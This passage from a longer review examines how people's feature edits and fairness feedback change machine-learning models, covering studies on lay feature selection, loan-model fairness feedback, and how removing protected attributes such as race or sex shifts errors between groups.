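| Emails, sorted into spam and other mail | Loss |
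| Logistic regression | Loss |
| Random forest or support vector machine, another standard method | No reliable change |

The effects were small. Judging by the published variances, sessions typically differed by about 0.02 in F1 with 500 documents and 0.01 with 5,000. Editing also helped models that the researchers had severely restricted, but those models still predicted badly. The amount of data affected the final score much more than editing did, so labelling more documents would probably have been a better use of people's time.

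The editors that ignored the score did no better than the others, even though they could not have overfitted to it. Hiding the score would therefore not be enough to make deleting features by intuition useful.

### Why people delete features that predict

Intuition fails partly because a word can predict the opposite of what it seems to mean. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) reports that "problems" is more common in favourable product reviews, where customers write "no more problems". "Fit" predicts a bad review of a car part, since customers tend to mention fit only when the part doesn't fit.

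Qu and colleagues trained each of their models on 200,000 Amazon reviews and used only words whose removal made the model significantly worse, so these patterns are not accidents of a small sample. They then asked 300 online workers whether each word indicated a positive or a negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Workers who got no help chose the right direction 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They also said that the system should use the word in only half of those cases, or 25% of the total.

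The researchers chose these words because they were puzzling, so the figures don't apply to features in general. The workers also gave opinions without editing a model, but an editor with the same opinions would delete many useful features.

Other workers saw additional information about each word, such as a pie chart of how many good and bad reviews contained it. The chart led more of them to choose the right direction and accept the word as evidence. It did not help them think of situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way, and they did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy. The best results came from combining the chart with example reviews or typical phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes".

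A puzzling feature can still be a bad one to use. Qu and colleagues mention a medical model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that hospitals treat patients with asthma more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs intensive care could then deny that care to patients with asthma, who had been surviving because of it. A doctor might therefore be right to delete asthma from the model, even if doing so lowered the model's score.

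### When advice about features helps

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, found large gains when a model had very few labelled documents to learn from. They asked eight people, mostly graduate students in computer science, which words would help to sort documents by topic. The researchers then used these answers in simulated training sessions. The model gave ten times as much weight to the words people had marked as relevant, but kept the others.

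| Task | F1 with 7 documents: no advice | With advice | F1 with 22 documents: no advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

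With so few documents, a learning algorithm has little evidence for preferring one word to another and spreads its weights over thousands of words. A person knows at once that "Mitch" distinguishes reports on Hurricane Mitch from those on Hurricane George. As documents accumulate, the algorithm can find such words itself, and the average gain in the table falls from 0.24 to 0.16. In a related experiment, keeping only the statistically best features helped when the model had few documents, but with 1,000 documents the model did better with all the features.

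The participants had an easier task than most editors because the list they judged included the 20 most informative words for each topic, which the researchers had identified from the labels of the whole collection. Even so, the participants missed about a third of these words. One participant passed over "ct", an important word in earnings reports, because she didn't realise it stood for cents.

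In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) gave users more freedom. Their 43 participants, none with a background in computer science, had twelve minutes to read 24 messages on four topics and highlight anything that would help a computer recognise each topic. They highlighted an average of 32 features each, and about 40% of these were new to the system, including phrases such as "space shuttle" and combinations such as "cold" with "flu".

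The researchers designed an algorithm that would work even with unreliable advice. To classify a new message, it fits a logistic regression that gives more weight to training messages similar to the new one. The highlighted features affect only how it measures similarity, so a bad suggestion distorts the result without removing any information. The participants' advice significantly improved this algorithm on average. It improved a rival method based on support vector machines by less, and more of the participants made that method worse with their suggestions.

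The participants' features were about half as informative as those a computer picked with access to all the labels. The computer's first choice for medicine was "writes", which no participant highlighted. People chose words related to the topic, which is a reasonable strategy but misses predictive words with no obvious link to it.

In both studies, people gave advice on a model trained on at most a few dozen labelled documents. They never saw a running score, and the computer treated their answers as suggestions. The results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues because Wu's participants deleted features outright, from a model trained on 400 reviews.

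### Discounting what people copied from the screen

Even without a score, the display can bias people's advice. For example, the computer may estimate from its training data that a word is probably relevant and show this estimate to a user, who agrees. If the computer then treats the agreement as independent evidence, it counts the same data twice.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, correct for this by working out what the user has added. They assume that people combine the displayed estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. In terms of odds, the probability that a word is relevant divided by the probability that it isn't, this gives:

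*user's own evidence = odds the user reports ÷ odds on the display*

If the display shows an 80% probability that "sturdy" is relevant, the odds are 4. A user who raises it to 90% reports odds of 9, so the user's own evidence has a strength of 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. The corrected model multiplies its original odds of 4 by 2.25 and gets 90%, as the user intended. An uncorrected model would multiply 4 by 9 and get 97%. If the user confirms the 80%, the evidence has a strength of 1 and changes nothing.

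The researchers tested this on a model that predicts the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in 500 reviews. They recruited 48 university students and researchers and excluded three for careless or incomplete answers. The remaining 45 used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 words and phrases was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the computer's estimates for the other 22.

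| Model | Mean squared error on 4,649 test reviews |
|---|---|
| No advice | 1.835 |
| Advice from people who saw no estimates | 1.749 |
| Advice from people who saw estimates, uncorrected | 1.744 |
| The same advice, corrected | 1.705 |

The correction reduced the error for all 22 people who had seen the computer's estimates. Their answers correlated at 0.46 with those estimates, compared with 0.33 for people who had not seen them, and the correction reduced their correlation to about zero.

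However, ten of the 22 said they had not paid much attention to the estimates. If that is true, the correction removed some of their own knowledge along with anything they had copied. Their predictions also improved, though by less on average. Part of the benefit may come from giving more weight to advice that differs from what the model has already learned.

Daee and colleagues tested a single round of advice, and their correction doesn't cover a score that changes after every edit. Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout" for that case. A program keeps the held-out data hidden from the user and compares the model's results there with its results on the training data. If the two are close, the program reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, so the user learns too little about the held-out cases to fit the model to their chance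 patterns.

In the experiment on pure noise, which used 10,000 held-out cases, this method prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by up to four percentage points. According to the theory behind the method, the achievable margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. For a county with 500 held-out records, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to show whether removing age had made any difference.

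## Retraining a model on lay feedback about fairness

In the experiments described so far, people edited a model to make it more accurate. Other participants have tried to make a loan model fairer by objecting to its decisions or changing how much each feature counts. Their combined feedback narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others, and feedback from individual participants often changed the model in opposite directions.

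### Turning features down instead of removing them

In the earliest of these experiments, *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022), 388 people examined a 26-feature logistic regression trained on a financial company's past loan decisions. The model accepted foreign applicants 0.718 times as often as citizens, compared with 0.854 times in the company's own decisions. This ratio measures demographic parity, with 1 meaning equal acceptance rates, and a common American legal benchmark treats a ratio below 0.8 as discrimination.

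Participants had 20 minutes to look through 300 applications. They could mark each decision as fair or unfair and drag bars to change the weights that the model used for that application. Adjusting weights is a milder form of feature selection, because in a logistic regression, halving a weight makes the feature count half as much, and a weight of zero removes it from the forecast. A zero weight differs slightly from deletion. After a deletion, the computer retrains the model, and the weights of related features shift to replace some of the lost information. Setting a weight to zero by hand leaves the other weights unchanged.

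Some participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* wanted this option when they asked to limit a feature's importance. Of the 18 criteria that participants wrote about the use of features, ten excluded certain features outright and eight set more detailed rules.

In the experiment by Nakao and colleagues, 230 participants changed the weights for an average of about four applications each. The researchers averaged the suggestions for each application and recalculated the decisions, which raised the ratio from 0.718 to 0.814. The new ratio is above the legal benchmark, but it covers only the applications participants had looked at, so it doesn't show how the new weights would work for other applicants.

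The researchers also built a separate model from each participant's average weights. Of the 230 participants, 115 raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and 115 lowered it, to 0.63. The two groups did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they differed on the applicant's credit risk level, joint mortgages and the type of loan. Participants evidently changed the gap between citizens and foreigners mainly through features other than nationality, many of them probably without knowing it.

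Participants marked 2,637 decisions as unfair, of which 58% were acceptances of citizens and only 14% were rejections of foreigners. A model that followed these objections would narrow the gap largely by refusing more citizens. The ratio rises whether foreigners gain loans or citizens lose them. More than half of the participants also had some programming experience or some familiarity with AI or statistics, so they were not strictly laypeople.

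### Turning objections into training data

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, tested lay feedback on a more complex model. They used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model used 49 features from past clients' records, including gender, age and marital status, to predict who would have difficulty repaying. They trained it on 70,000 cases and held out another 30,000.

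In the first of two studies, 58 laypeople had 20 minutes to review as many of 1,000 further applications as they liked. They could mark the model's decision on each as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also raised or lowered feature weights. They did not see how their feedback affected the model.

If a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers added the application to the training data with the opposite decision as the correct answer. For example, if the model rejected a 24-year-old nurse and a participant objected, the new training data would include a 24-year-old nurse recorded as a good borrower, and the retrained model would become a little more likely to accept similar applicants. The researchers added decisions marked as fair without changing them. They also weighted the cases to balance the feedback against the original records.

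Weights affect XGBoost less directly than they affect a logistic regression. The program can be set to consider only a random selection of features each time it extends a tree, and XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* shows that the weights influence which features are selected. If the program draws one of four equally weighted features, each has a 25% chance of being drawn. Halving the weight of gender reduces its chance to 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or 14%, but the program can still use gender without restriction whenever it is drawn. In the forum thread *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, a programmer complains that the trees did not reflect the weights chosen for three features. A layperson who drags a bar to make income count more might be just as surprised by the result.

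### Small gains in the first study

The researchers retrained the model in three ways: with all the marks, with only the "unfair" marks, and with the marks and weights together. The table shows the results for a shared model trained on everyone's feedback. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model accepts good borrowers.

| Measure | Before feedback | All marks | Only "unfair" marks | Marks and weights |
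|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
| Demographic parity ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Demographic parity ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Demographic parity ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity gap, gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Equal opportunity gap, marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
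| Equal opportunity gap, age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Every method improved both fairness measures for all three protected attributes. The improvements were small, some too small to show after rounding, and no ratio reached 0.8.

The percentages that Taka and colleagues report are relative changes, which can make small differences look large. The largest loss of accuracy, reported as 2.47%, is 1.64 percentage points. The ratios improved by 2.02% on average, which for gender meant a rise from 0.76 to 0.77. The equal opportunity gaps shrank by 7.01% on average, or less than two percentage points. With one method, the difference between men and women in how often a positive forecast is correct grew by 59%, but only from 0.02 to 0.03.

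The researchers also trained a personal model for each participant, using only that person's feedback. When the training used only the "unfair" marks, about a quarter of participants made demographic parity worse for gender, and most of them also made it worse for age and marital status. By the average odds difference, which combines the gaps in both kinds of error, nearly everyone improved the model's treatment of gender, but most worsened its treatment of age and marital status. Whether someone's feedback helped therefore depends on the measure and the attribute. Participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain the differences.

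The personal results are also less precise than they look. The computer retrained a person's model after every mark, and the scores varied so much that the researchers reported the average over all versions. A participant who made the model less fair on average may still have ended with a fairer one, or the reverse.

### Were participants judging affordability?

Some of the features that people adjusted most often were not protected attributes. The next table includes figures from the second study, which is described below. Each percentage is the average change in a feature's weight, relative to the weight the model had given it.

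| Feature | First study: people who changed it | Average change | Second study: people who changed it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 39 | −63% | 28 | +5% |
| Gender | 28 | −73% | 26 | infinite |
| Years in current job | 25 | +105% | 33 | +3% |
| Owns property | 23 | +283% | 27 | +120% |
| Age | 23 | +63% | 44 | −2% |
| Income | 22 | +313% | 39 | +7% |
| Marital status | 22 | +134% | 23 | +47% |

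Taka and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged fairness by affordability, meaning that a fair model accepts people who can repay and rejects those who can't. The increases for income, property and time in a job fit this reading. In the earlier experiment by Nakao and colleagues, 26% of participants mentioned affordability when explaining how they judged fairness, more than mentioned any other standard. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) found that four of 30 participants judged a credit model mainly by whether it used the right facts about ability to pay.

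Affordability explains the rest of the table less well. A car is an asset, yet participants in the first study reduced its weight by more than half, while those in the second slightly raised it. The first group also raised the weights of age and marital status, which are hard to connect with ability to pay except through guesses about careers or second incomes. The averages are unreliable too, since a small change to a tiny weight produces a large percentage. The infinite figure for gender presumably means that its weight started at zero in at least one case. Affordability probably explains some of the changes, but the weights alone can't show what participants had in mind.

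If many participants did judge affordability, demographic parity is a poor test of whether they succeeded. A participant who gives income more weight because it predicts repayment may widen the gap between young and old applicants and still consider the result fairer.

### Watching the fairness measures change

Participants in the first study could not see how their feedback affected the model, which might explain their mixed results. Taka and colleagues therefore ran a second study, which the paper's first version, *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness* (2023), did not include. In the second study, 66 participants reviewed 100 applications. They could mark decisions as unfair and change weights, but could no longer mark decisions as fair. After each piece of feedback, the computer retrained that participant's model and updated its accuracy, demographic parity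 ratios and average odds differences on the screen. Participants could undo their latest change.

The researchers later combined the feedback into a shared model, with these results on held-out cases:

| Measure | Before feedback | "Unfair" marks | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Demographic parity ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Demographic parity ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
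| Demographic parity ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Average odds difference, gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average odds difference, marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average odds difference, age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Feedback from people who could see the measures did not make the shared model fairer overall. Only the ratio for marital status clearly improved, and only when the researchers left out the weights. With the weights included, all three ratios fell. The researchers say the changes for gender were so slight that the model still counts as fair, but the ratio of 0.78 is below their benchmark of 0.8.

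This result doesn't prove that seeing the measures was useless or harmful. The second model started with higher ratios, which left less room for improvement, and was trained on only 10,000 cases. No comparison group worked on the same model without seeing the measures. The test set of about 1,000 cases was also small for comparing several age groups, so chance may account for part of the decline.

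The screen may also have shown the wrong measures. Before starting, 31 of the 66 participants chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them. The researchers matched this statement to counterfactual fairness, which they tested by changing a person's recorded gender, age or marital status and checking whether the decision stayed the same. The screen did not show this measure, although these participants could still have acted on the ones it did show. Another 25 participants chose a statement about groups, which was closer to what the screen displayed.

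Participants also had trouble using the information. In their comments, 21 called the interface complex or confusing, and 17 said there was too much information or too little time. When asked how they had checked fairness, 36 said they had used the demographic parity ratio, and 35 said they had looked through applications and judged by intuition. The researchers recommend allowing at least an hour instead of 20 minutes.

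*FairLoop* (2025), a newer tool, helps users correct a neural network that predicts the next step in a business process, such as cancer screening. Users can inspect a decision tree that approximates the network, but the tool has no built-in fairness measures, and its developers have not yet formally assessed whether the corrections work.

### One shared model or one for each person

In the second study, the personal models reduced the average odds difference for age from 0.34 to 0.32 on average, while the shared model raised it to 0.39 or 0.42. For gender, both kinds of model became slightly less fair. Combining people's feedback can therefore affect fairness differently from the average effect of each person's feedback alone.

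One likely reason is that many participants reviewed the same applications, because the researchers did not randomise the order. Suppose ten of the 66 participants object to the same rejection. The shared training data then contain ten copies of that application with the decision reversed, and the 56 people who did not object have no influence. Some of them may have thought the rejection fair, but the second study gave them no way to record that. Others may never have looked at the application. The participants' models also diverged as they worked, so two people could object to opposite decisions about the same applicant. Taka and colleagues acknowledge that the combined data were repetitive and possibly contradictory.

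Nakao and colleagues also divided their participants into high and low groups on six measures of national culture, such as tolerance of uncertainty, and averaged the weights within each group. Every group's averaged weights raised the ratio, to between 0.79 and 0.89, even though half of all the individuals had lowered it. But the researchers averaged a group's weights separately for each application, whereas each individual's model applied one set of weights to everyone. This difference in method may explain the contrast as much as any benefit of combining people's judgments.

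A bank can't use a different model for each person who gave feedback, because every applicant needs a single decision. Personal models are more useful for showing what each person's feedback would do. Taka and colleagues suggest that developers might use them to find people whose feedback makes a model less fair, and leave that feedback out. They recognise that this requires choosing a fairness measure in advance. If the developers choose it, the laypeople no longer determine what fairness means, and feedback from someone who cares about affordability could be excluded because it doesn't improve demographic parity.

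### Negotiating a measure first

Laypeople could instead agree on a fairness measure before anyone changes the model. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure for this called EARN (explain, ask, review and negotiate). In individual sessions, 18 people with no background in AI used software that explained eight fairness measures using a credit model's decisions. Each participant ranked their three favourite measures and chose how much unfairness to tolerate. The researchers then formed three teams of people with differing preferences and asked each team to agree on a measure.

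Seven participants ranked conditional statistical parity first. This measure compares acceptance rates between groups only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as men and women with the same type of job. Most of the others preferred counterfactual fairness or consistency, which requires similar people to get the same decision. Nobody ranked ordinary demographic parity first, although it is among the measures specialists use most.

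The teams negotiated in different ways:

- The first eliminated unpopular measures by majority vote. It chose conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check when an applicant complained.
- The second insisted on unanimity and reached a deadlock, because nobody changed their mind after hearing the others. It escaped by combining conditional statistical parity with both individual measures.
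- The third held a debate, dominated by two members. It put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All three teams thus reached agreement by combining measures, which is an achievement for people who had just learned what the measures were. But this also postponed part of the conflict, because the teams did not retrain the model and so never had to decide what to give up if improving one measure made another worse.

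Counterfactual fairness, in the simple form used here, is also very easy to satisfy. A model without access to gender always passes the test for gender, because changing a field the model doesn't use can't change its decision. The model could still reject women more often because of features linked to gender. A team that prioritizes this measure has in effect chosen to remove protected attributes. Conditional statistical parity has a related weakness. One participant noticed that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing people with the same history may hide a disadvantage of being young.

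Later work suggests that people may not want a single measure of fairness. *I think this is fair* had 30 participants and analysed the choices of 26 who judged the model by its results. They picked features on which the model should not discriminate, and 19 of the 20 available features received at least one vote. Twenty-one people chose gender, and 15 chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different features. Ten changed their ranking of the features after seeing the measures, usually by moving one feature. Negotiating over every combination of features and measures would be much harder than anything the three teams attempted.

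### Testing against the original records

Taka and colleagues calculated all their accuracy figures by comparing a retrained model's predictions with the original records of who had difficulty repaying. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model still predicts repayment, but an odd way to judge the feedback. When a participant objects to a decision that the records support, the researchers train the model to disagree with the records and then count that disagreement as an error. The procedure therefore causes some loss of accuracy whether the participant or the record is right.

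*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that many fairness measures also rely on "true" labels, and that researchers rarely measure how biased those labels are. This problem affects equal opportunity and the average odds difference, but not demographic parity, which uses only the model's decisions.

Biased records distort some fairness measures more than others. Suppose two groups each contain 50 good and 50 bad borrowers, but the records wrongly list 10 of the good borrowers in the second group as bad. A perfect model accepts only the 100 good borrowers. Judged by the records, it satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts every good borrower in both groups. But it also appears to accept 10 of the 60 bad borrowers in the second group and none in the first, so its average odds difference is about 8 percentage points and its accuracy is only 95%. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves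 a general version of this result. With this kind of bias and under certain conditions, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is also the best model in reality, whereas requiring both error rates to be equal across groups can rule out the best model. This counts against the suggestion by Taka and colleagues that the average odds difference is a good measure for evaluating feedback on gender.

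The usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy can reverse when models are tested on unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) compared several methods for making models fairer, using school performance data. It trained the models on biased labels and tested them on both biased and unbiased ones. Greater fairness reduced accuracy on the biased labels but increased it on the unbiased ones. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

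Loan data don't come with a second, unbiased set of labels, so nobody can say whether the lay feedback corrected errors in the records or introduced new ones. In the first study, the 1,000 applications that participants reviewed had no known outcomes at all, so the researchers reversed the model's predictions without knowing which were wrong. The second study drew its applications from data with known outcomes, so researchers could count how many of the decisions marked as unfair were also mistaken. That share would suggest whether people had noticed errors or were applying a different standard. However, the paper describes these 100 applications both as an extra sample and as part of the test set. If they were part of the test set, the training data may have contained reversed labels for up to a tenth of the test cases, which would lower the measured accuracy.

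The studies also did not compare lay feedback with random feedback. Retraining on randomly reversed decisions would make the model worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones, and a model with less information often treats groups more alike. This could partly explain the small improvements in fairness in the first study, which came with a small loss of accuracy. Retraining the model on an equal number of random reversals would show how much of the change came from people's judgement.

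## How removing a feature changes errors between groups

When laypeople vote on features, they usually reject race and often reject sex. A model without such a protected attribute is called blind, and one that uses it is called aware. On the Broward data, the models built only from widely accepted features had fairly equal error rates between groups, but removing a feature can make errors far less equal. Two invented examples show what the result depends on.

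### When the feature corrects another input

Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, A and B. In each group, half the people have a 20% risk of reoffending and half have a 60% risk. Police patrol B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so people in B have more arrests on record for the same behaviour:

| | Lower-risk half (20%) | Higher-risk half (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 arrests | 2 arrests |
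| Group B | 2 arrests | 4 arrests |

The model flags anyone whose estimated risk is above 35%. An aware model can distinguish all four kinds of people, so it flags only the higher-risk half of each group. In each group, 30 of the 50 people it flags reoffend and 20 do not. Of the 50 it leaves unflagged, 10 reoffend and 40 do not. It therefore classifies 70 of the 100 people in each group correctly and wrongly flags 20 of the 60 who do not reoffend.

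A blind model uses only the number of arrests. Of the 100 people with two arrests, 50 are from A and have a 60% risk, and 50 are from B and have a 20% risk. The model assigns all 100 the average risk, 40%, and flags them. Nothing changes for the people from A, but the model now flags all 50 from B.

| | Aware model, A | Aware model, B | Blind model, A | Blind model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
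| False positive rate | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Overall accuracy falls from 70% to 55%. A cutoff of 45% would reduce the damage but not remove the inequality between the groups. The blind model would then flag nobody in A and the higher-risk half of B, so the false positive rate would be 0% in A and 33% in B.

Group membership alone does not predict reoffending in this example, since 40 of every 100 people reoffend in both groups. It matters only because what an arrest predicts depends on the group. Checks that assess one feature at a time can miss this. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, measure how strongly each feature depends on the recorded outcome, and treat a feature such as race or sex as sensitive only if the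 link is strong. On four standard datasets, they found that several features usually considered sensitive did not lead to unequal results, and argue against banning those. Their test would rightly permit group membership here, but it would not show how removing it affects group B.

A similar problem occurs in medical records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. The cancer was slightly more common among Black participants, but 5.9% of them reported a family history of it, compared with 8.4% of white participants. This is probably because more Black participants did not know their relatives' medical history or had never been asked about it. A record of no family history was therefore weaker evidence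 of low risk for Black patients than for white patients.

In the aware model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02 for Black participants. The blind model applied a factor of 1.26 to everyone and underestimated the risk for Black participants. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample, 74.4% of the half that the aware model rated riskiest, and 66.1% of the half that the blind model rated riskiest. Poor records do not explain the whole shift, because among participants without a reported family history, the aware model still gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of white participants. The AUC was 0.606 for the blind model and 0.613 for the aware model, so a feature can have a large effect on who gets screened while barely improving overall accuracy.

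### When the recorded outcome is distorted

In the second example, 30% of each group reoffends, but the records show rearrests for 20% of A and 40% of B. Police miss some reoffenders in A and arrest some people in B who have not reoffended. The model's only feature is group membership, and the cutoff is again 35%.

The aware model learns the recorded rates, so it flags everyone in B and nobody in A. Its false positive rate is 100% in B and 0% in A, and it classifies 50% of people correctly. The blind model estimates a 30% risk for everyone and flags nobody. Its false positive rate is 0% in both groups, and it classifies 70% of people correctly. The blind model is useless for deciding whom to detain, but it does not disadvantage B for being policed more.

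An analyst who has only the arrest records would probably choose the wrong model:

| Mean squared error | Aware model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Tested against recorded rearrests | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Tested against true reoffending | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Removing a feature therefore makes errors less equal between groups if the feature was correcting for a distortion in the other inputs. It makes them more equal if the feature was carrying a distortion from the recorded outcome into the forecasts. Heavier policing caused the distortion in both examples, but group membership corrected for it in one and carried it into the forecasts in the other.

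Real records may contain both distortions. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes two hypothetical people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on crime, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. That person is therefore less likely to reoffend but more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on rearrests will raise this person's score when it should lower it.

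They prove a general rule for such cases: an analyst should leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is linked to the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions. The rule applies to mean squared error in models where the feature has a linear effect.

Nobody observes true reoffending, so the researchers simulated it under different assumptions, using 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Leaving out the place of arrest improved the forecasts if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Most of the online workers in the 2018 survey of COMPAS topics called neighbourhood safety unfair to use. Whether following their judgement would reduce accuracy depends on facts about policing that researchers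 cannot get from arrest data.

Health data offer a better test because they can include both a distorted outcome and a measure closer to the true one. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Black patients tend to cost less than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model on 150 features and another on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the next year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients. The researchers removed past costs and demographics together, so the result does not show the effect of removing race alone.

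### How a removed feature comes back

Both examples assume that the blind model's remaining features do not reveal people's groups. In practice they often do, by acting as proxies for group membership. In the first example, an arrest count of zero identifies someone from A, and a count of four identifies someone from B. If each group lived in its own district and the model used people's addresses, the addresses would reveal everyone's group, and removing group membership would change nothing.

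Ordinary facts about a person can indicate their race. American lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for most loans, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) compares five such methods on voter records and finds all of them reasonably well calibrated. A method that uses the full name performed best. Few risk models use names as features, but in a model with many features, other combinations may carry similar information about race.

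A proxy also gains weight when an analyst removes the feature it is related to. Suppose a linear regression predicts the chance that a borrower will default. Each year in the current job lowers the forecast by 1 percentage point, and each year of age lowers it by 0.5 points. People with one more year in their job are on average 0.8 years older. If the analyst removes age and retrains the model, the weight of job tenure becomes:

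*new weight = old weight + weight of age × extra age per year in the job = −1 + (−0.5 × 0.8) = −1.4*

Once the model stops using age, young applicants no longer lose points for being young, but they lose more points for the short job histories that go with it. The change also affects people who don't fit this pattern, such as a 50-year-old who has just changed jobs. That applicant used to get credit for age but is now scored like any other new employee, most of whom are younger.

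Removing all the proxies as well is rarely feasible. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) notes that it is hard to find "legitimate" features with no correlation to race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that even a strong correlation need not disqualify a feature, as with education in hiring. But they also point out that until the 1960s American officials used literacy tests, without mentioning race, to keep Black citizens from voting. Which proxies to allow is a moral question, and voting on each feature separately does not settle it. People who reject age but accept job tenure may not realise that tenure is partly a proxy for age.

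The examples also show that banning more features does not always make a model fairer. Removing addresses as well as group membership would make the model in the first example flag all of B again, but would stop the model in the second from doing so.

### Sex in recidivism scores

COMPAS scores do not take sex into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward data to compare how often men and women with the same score reoffended. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this gap of about two points held across the scale. A woman with a score of 5 (medium risk) is therefore about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 3 (low risk).

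As in the first worked example, the same history predicts different risks for different groups. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. If a risk score ignores sex, a court that detained everyone above a certain score would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a model with access to sex could achieve the same public safety while detaining fewer people, particularly women. Some judges already discount women's scores informally, and Wisconsin uses separate risk scales for men and women.

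However, this evidence relies on records of reoffending. If police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same offence, part of the gap comes from policing rather than behaviour. Only a large difference in policing could explain a gap of this size, but we cannot rule one out from the scores alone. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime instead of minor crime, because they expect records of violent crime to be less biased.

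### Who gains from a blind model

A model that excludes race and gender can benefit a previously disadvantaged group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform that uses such a model. If a lender prices loans according to risk, it should earn similar returns from every group. This lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% from women and 8.3% from men. Women evidently paid too much for their level of risk, and Black borrowers paid too little.

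The platform would not release its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same features. Without race and gender, the model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, although it barely changed the AUC (0.667 compared with 0.665). With these features included, approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and interest rates for Black borrowers would rise by an average of 0.8 points. Someone who wants to widen Black applicants' access to credit might therefore prefer the model without race and gender, even though its estimates are less accurate.

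The blind cancer model that Zink and colleagues tested also underestimated Black people's risk. A low estimate helped Black people who wanted a loan but harmed those who needed cancer screening. The same error can help or harm people, depending on what happens to those with high scores.

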